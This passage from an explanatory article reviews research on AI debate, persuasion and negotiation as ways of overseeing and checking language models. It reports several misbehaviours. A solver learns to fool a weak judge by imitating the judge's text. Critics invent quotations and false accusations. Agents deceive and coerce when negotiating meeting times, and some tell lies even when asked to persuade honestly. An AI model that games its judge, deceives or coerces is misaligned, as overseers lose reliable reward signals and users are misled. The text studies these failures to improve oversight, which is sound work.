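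Noukhovitch and colleagues call the listener's exploitation of the speaker manipulation. They find in work by Jaques and colleagues and by Eccles and colleagues the assumption that more influence means better communication, and they object to it because the exploited speaker's messages also have a great deal of influence. The exploitation doesn't show up in the agents' total loss either. When the targets are 120° apart, the total is the same whether each agent loses 60° or one loses 0° and the other 120°. The sum of squared losses is 7,200 in the even case and 14,400 in the uneven one, so the researchers suggest using it to choose training settings, then checking that each agent does better than it would without communication.

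A speaker with nothing to gain may learn to stop talking, so exploiting the speaker can be a problem even for a designer who only wants the listener to learn the truth. Noukhovitch and colleagues found this in a game where two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. Without communication, the agent that moved first took nearly everything. When each agent could choose whether to reveal its proposals, the first hid all of them, while the second tried to share its own. After the researchers changed how the game ended to remove the first agent's advantage, both agents learned to communicate and earned more by doing so.

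### Two speakers and a judge

Conflict between speakers might help the listener, even where conflict between the listener and a single speaker hurts. In debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two speakers argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Each speaker's reward rises with the judge's belief in its answer, whether or not that answer is true. This amounts to two belief-shift rewards with opposite assigned conclusions. The hope is that each speaker will expose the other's false claims, so that the true side usually wins.

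Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared judges who saw a debate with judges who saw arguments from a single persuader, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The questions were about short stories that the speakers could read and the judges couldn't. The researchers had each speaker write 16 versions of an argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive, without training the speakers. As they selected more heavily for persuasiveness, judges of debates became more accurate and judges of single persuaders became less accurate.

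In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of question. The reward was the probability that a model judge gave to the speaker's side. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single persuader left it about the same.

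| Experiment | Judge | No speaker | Single persuader | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Language model | Not reported | 68% | 77% |

By the end of training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start, while single persuaders quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that won more often with the training judge also won more often with a different judge (a correlation of 0.98), but this relationship was weaker for single persuaders (0.51). This suggests that single persuaders had partly learned the training judge's quirks.

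Much of the benefit came from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. When the judge read arguments from two persuaders who had never seen each other's, it was right 75 per cent of the time, only 2 percentage points less than with debate. A designer might therefore get most of the improvement in judging by training one persuader and having it argue both answers. But the judge became more accurate as the debaters trained and not as the persuader trained, so the gap could widen with more training.

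### Debate under heavier training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems. The model played both a solver and a critic, and a much weaker model, which stayed fixed, judged whether the solver's answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

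When the solver trained alone, it learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic, and its real accuracy was falling while its reward rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it from an answer key. The critic made only a small difference to peak accuracy, but it also helped accuracy hold up as training continued. That is probably more useful, because a designer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

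In early tests, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which swayed the judge, and it soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words, and they expect speakers to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did at first but rarely did by the end, because its reward came only from the judge's votes against the solver. In the courtroom, the prosecutors' reward also overrode their instructions.

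Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether or not the solver was right, which is in effect a belief-accuracy reward. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model learned to recognise correct solutions when the researchers trained it as a judge. They suggest that the fixed judge responded too little or too inconsistently to arguments for the critic to learn which ones worked. So a reward that depends on the truth can still train a speaker poorly if the listener hardly responds to good arguments.

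### What competition needs in order to help

The story experiments gave debaters a source that the judge could trust. A program checked every quotation against the text, and Khan and colleagues told the judge to believe only those that matched. They say that without this check, the speaker with the wrong answer could make up a different story. A courtroom would have the same problem if jurors couldn't see the evidence list. A defence lawyer could deny that a confession existed, and a juror would have only one speaker's word against the other's.

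Debate may still help somewhat when the judge has no source to check. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, with no documents for the judge to consult. They selected people so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single persuader barely changed it (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). The improvement from debate is unlikely to be chance, but the percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, which would be too few to show that their final accuracy was better than a coin toss.

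A judge also has to be able to use what it hears. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 per cent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, and a critic helped the judge in three of them. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic and took its objections on trust. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

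When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy almost to its level with the ordinary judge, though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

Finally, truth has to be easier to defend than falsehood. Khan and colleagues found that, on their stories, the same model won more often when it argued for the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as the models became more persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were most persuasive when they defended what they already believed, which supports the idea that lying convincingly is hard. But a model's beliefs can be wrong, so this advantage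 would sometimes help a model defend a mistake it confidently believes. Carro and colleagues also saw the opposite tendency in groups of similar model judges, where a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer did.

### Lies, arguments and threats in a negotiation

Most listeners hear from only one interested party. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models can exploit this. In one test, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The first agent had instructions to get its preferred slot by persuasion, by deception (giving false information) or by coercion (threatening and imposing penalties). In the comparison runs, it negotiated fairly.

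| Instruction | Won its preferred slot | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36% | 35% |
| Deceive | 70% | 13% |
| Coerce | 54% | 45% |

Agents that negotiated fairly won their preferred slot in only 3 per cent of runs. Agents that persuaded or coerced won it far more often, but many of their negotiations collapsed, leaving both users without a meeting. Persuasion typically failed when the second agent offered a compromise and the first turned it down. The failure rate for coercion may be too high, since those negotiations had a limit of eight turns rather than twelve.

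These agents were following instructions, so the results don't show what training would teach them. But a speaker rewarded for the slot it won would have had the most to gain from lying. Asking for honest persuasion may not prevent lying. In three further tests, the listener had to approve or reject a proposal. When Smith and colleagues told the speaker to persuade without making things up, 57 per cent of the conversations still contained a false claim.

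### Teaching listeners when to change their minds

A designer can also train the listener. It should learn both to resist persuasion and to accept it, because a listener that never changes its mind can't learn from an honest speaker. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to do both in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Unlike the positive listening loss, their method rewards a reaction only if it leads to more correct answers.

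The researchers, who also developed LACIE, had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn a model wrote several alternative replies, some meant to persuade and others to accept or resist persuasion, so the conversation branched. A reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points scored by the replies that followed from it. Saying "I disagree" could therefore score well without containing an answer, if it kept the models from settling on a wrong one.

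The researchers paired better and worse replies from the same point in a conversation and trained models to prefer the better ones. In half the pairs, the listener should have accepted, and in the other half it should have resisted. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of pair.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. In the misinformation test, another model argued for false answers over several rounds. In the challenge test, the user replied to every answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

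| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| Accepting only | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| Resisting only | 15% | 44% | 43% |
| Both | 23% | 73% | 73% |

The models trained only to accept saw only examples where accepting was right, yet they became much easier to mislead. If rewarding only good reactions has this effect, a loss that rewards every reaction would probably do at least as much damage in a language model. Training only to resist protected best against misinformation, but the model's accuracy before any challenge was much lower and varied widely between runs.

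Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested models on an even mix of correct and incorrect persuasion. Training on both kinds raised average accuracy across three models from 49 to 64 per cent. It also helped models work together. When an untrained 70B model discussed questions with a weaker 8B model, the pair's accuracy fell by 8.7 points if they spoke in the worse order, because the weaker model often talked the stronger one out of a correct answer. After training, the order hardly mattered, and average accuracy rose from 71.7 to 74.2 per cent.

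The trained models decided mainly by comparing how plausible they found the two answers and paid little attention to how confident the other speaker sounded. This works for trivia, where the listener has knowledge of its own, but it would offer much less protection in a negotiation over a meeting time. If the other agent says that its user is free only on Tuesday, the listener has no knowledge of its own to judge that claim against.
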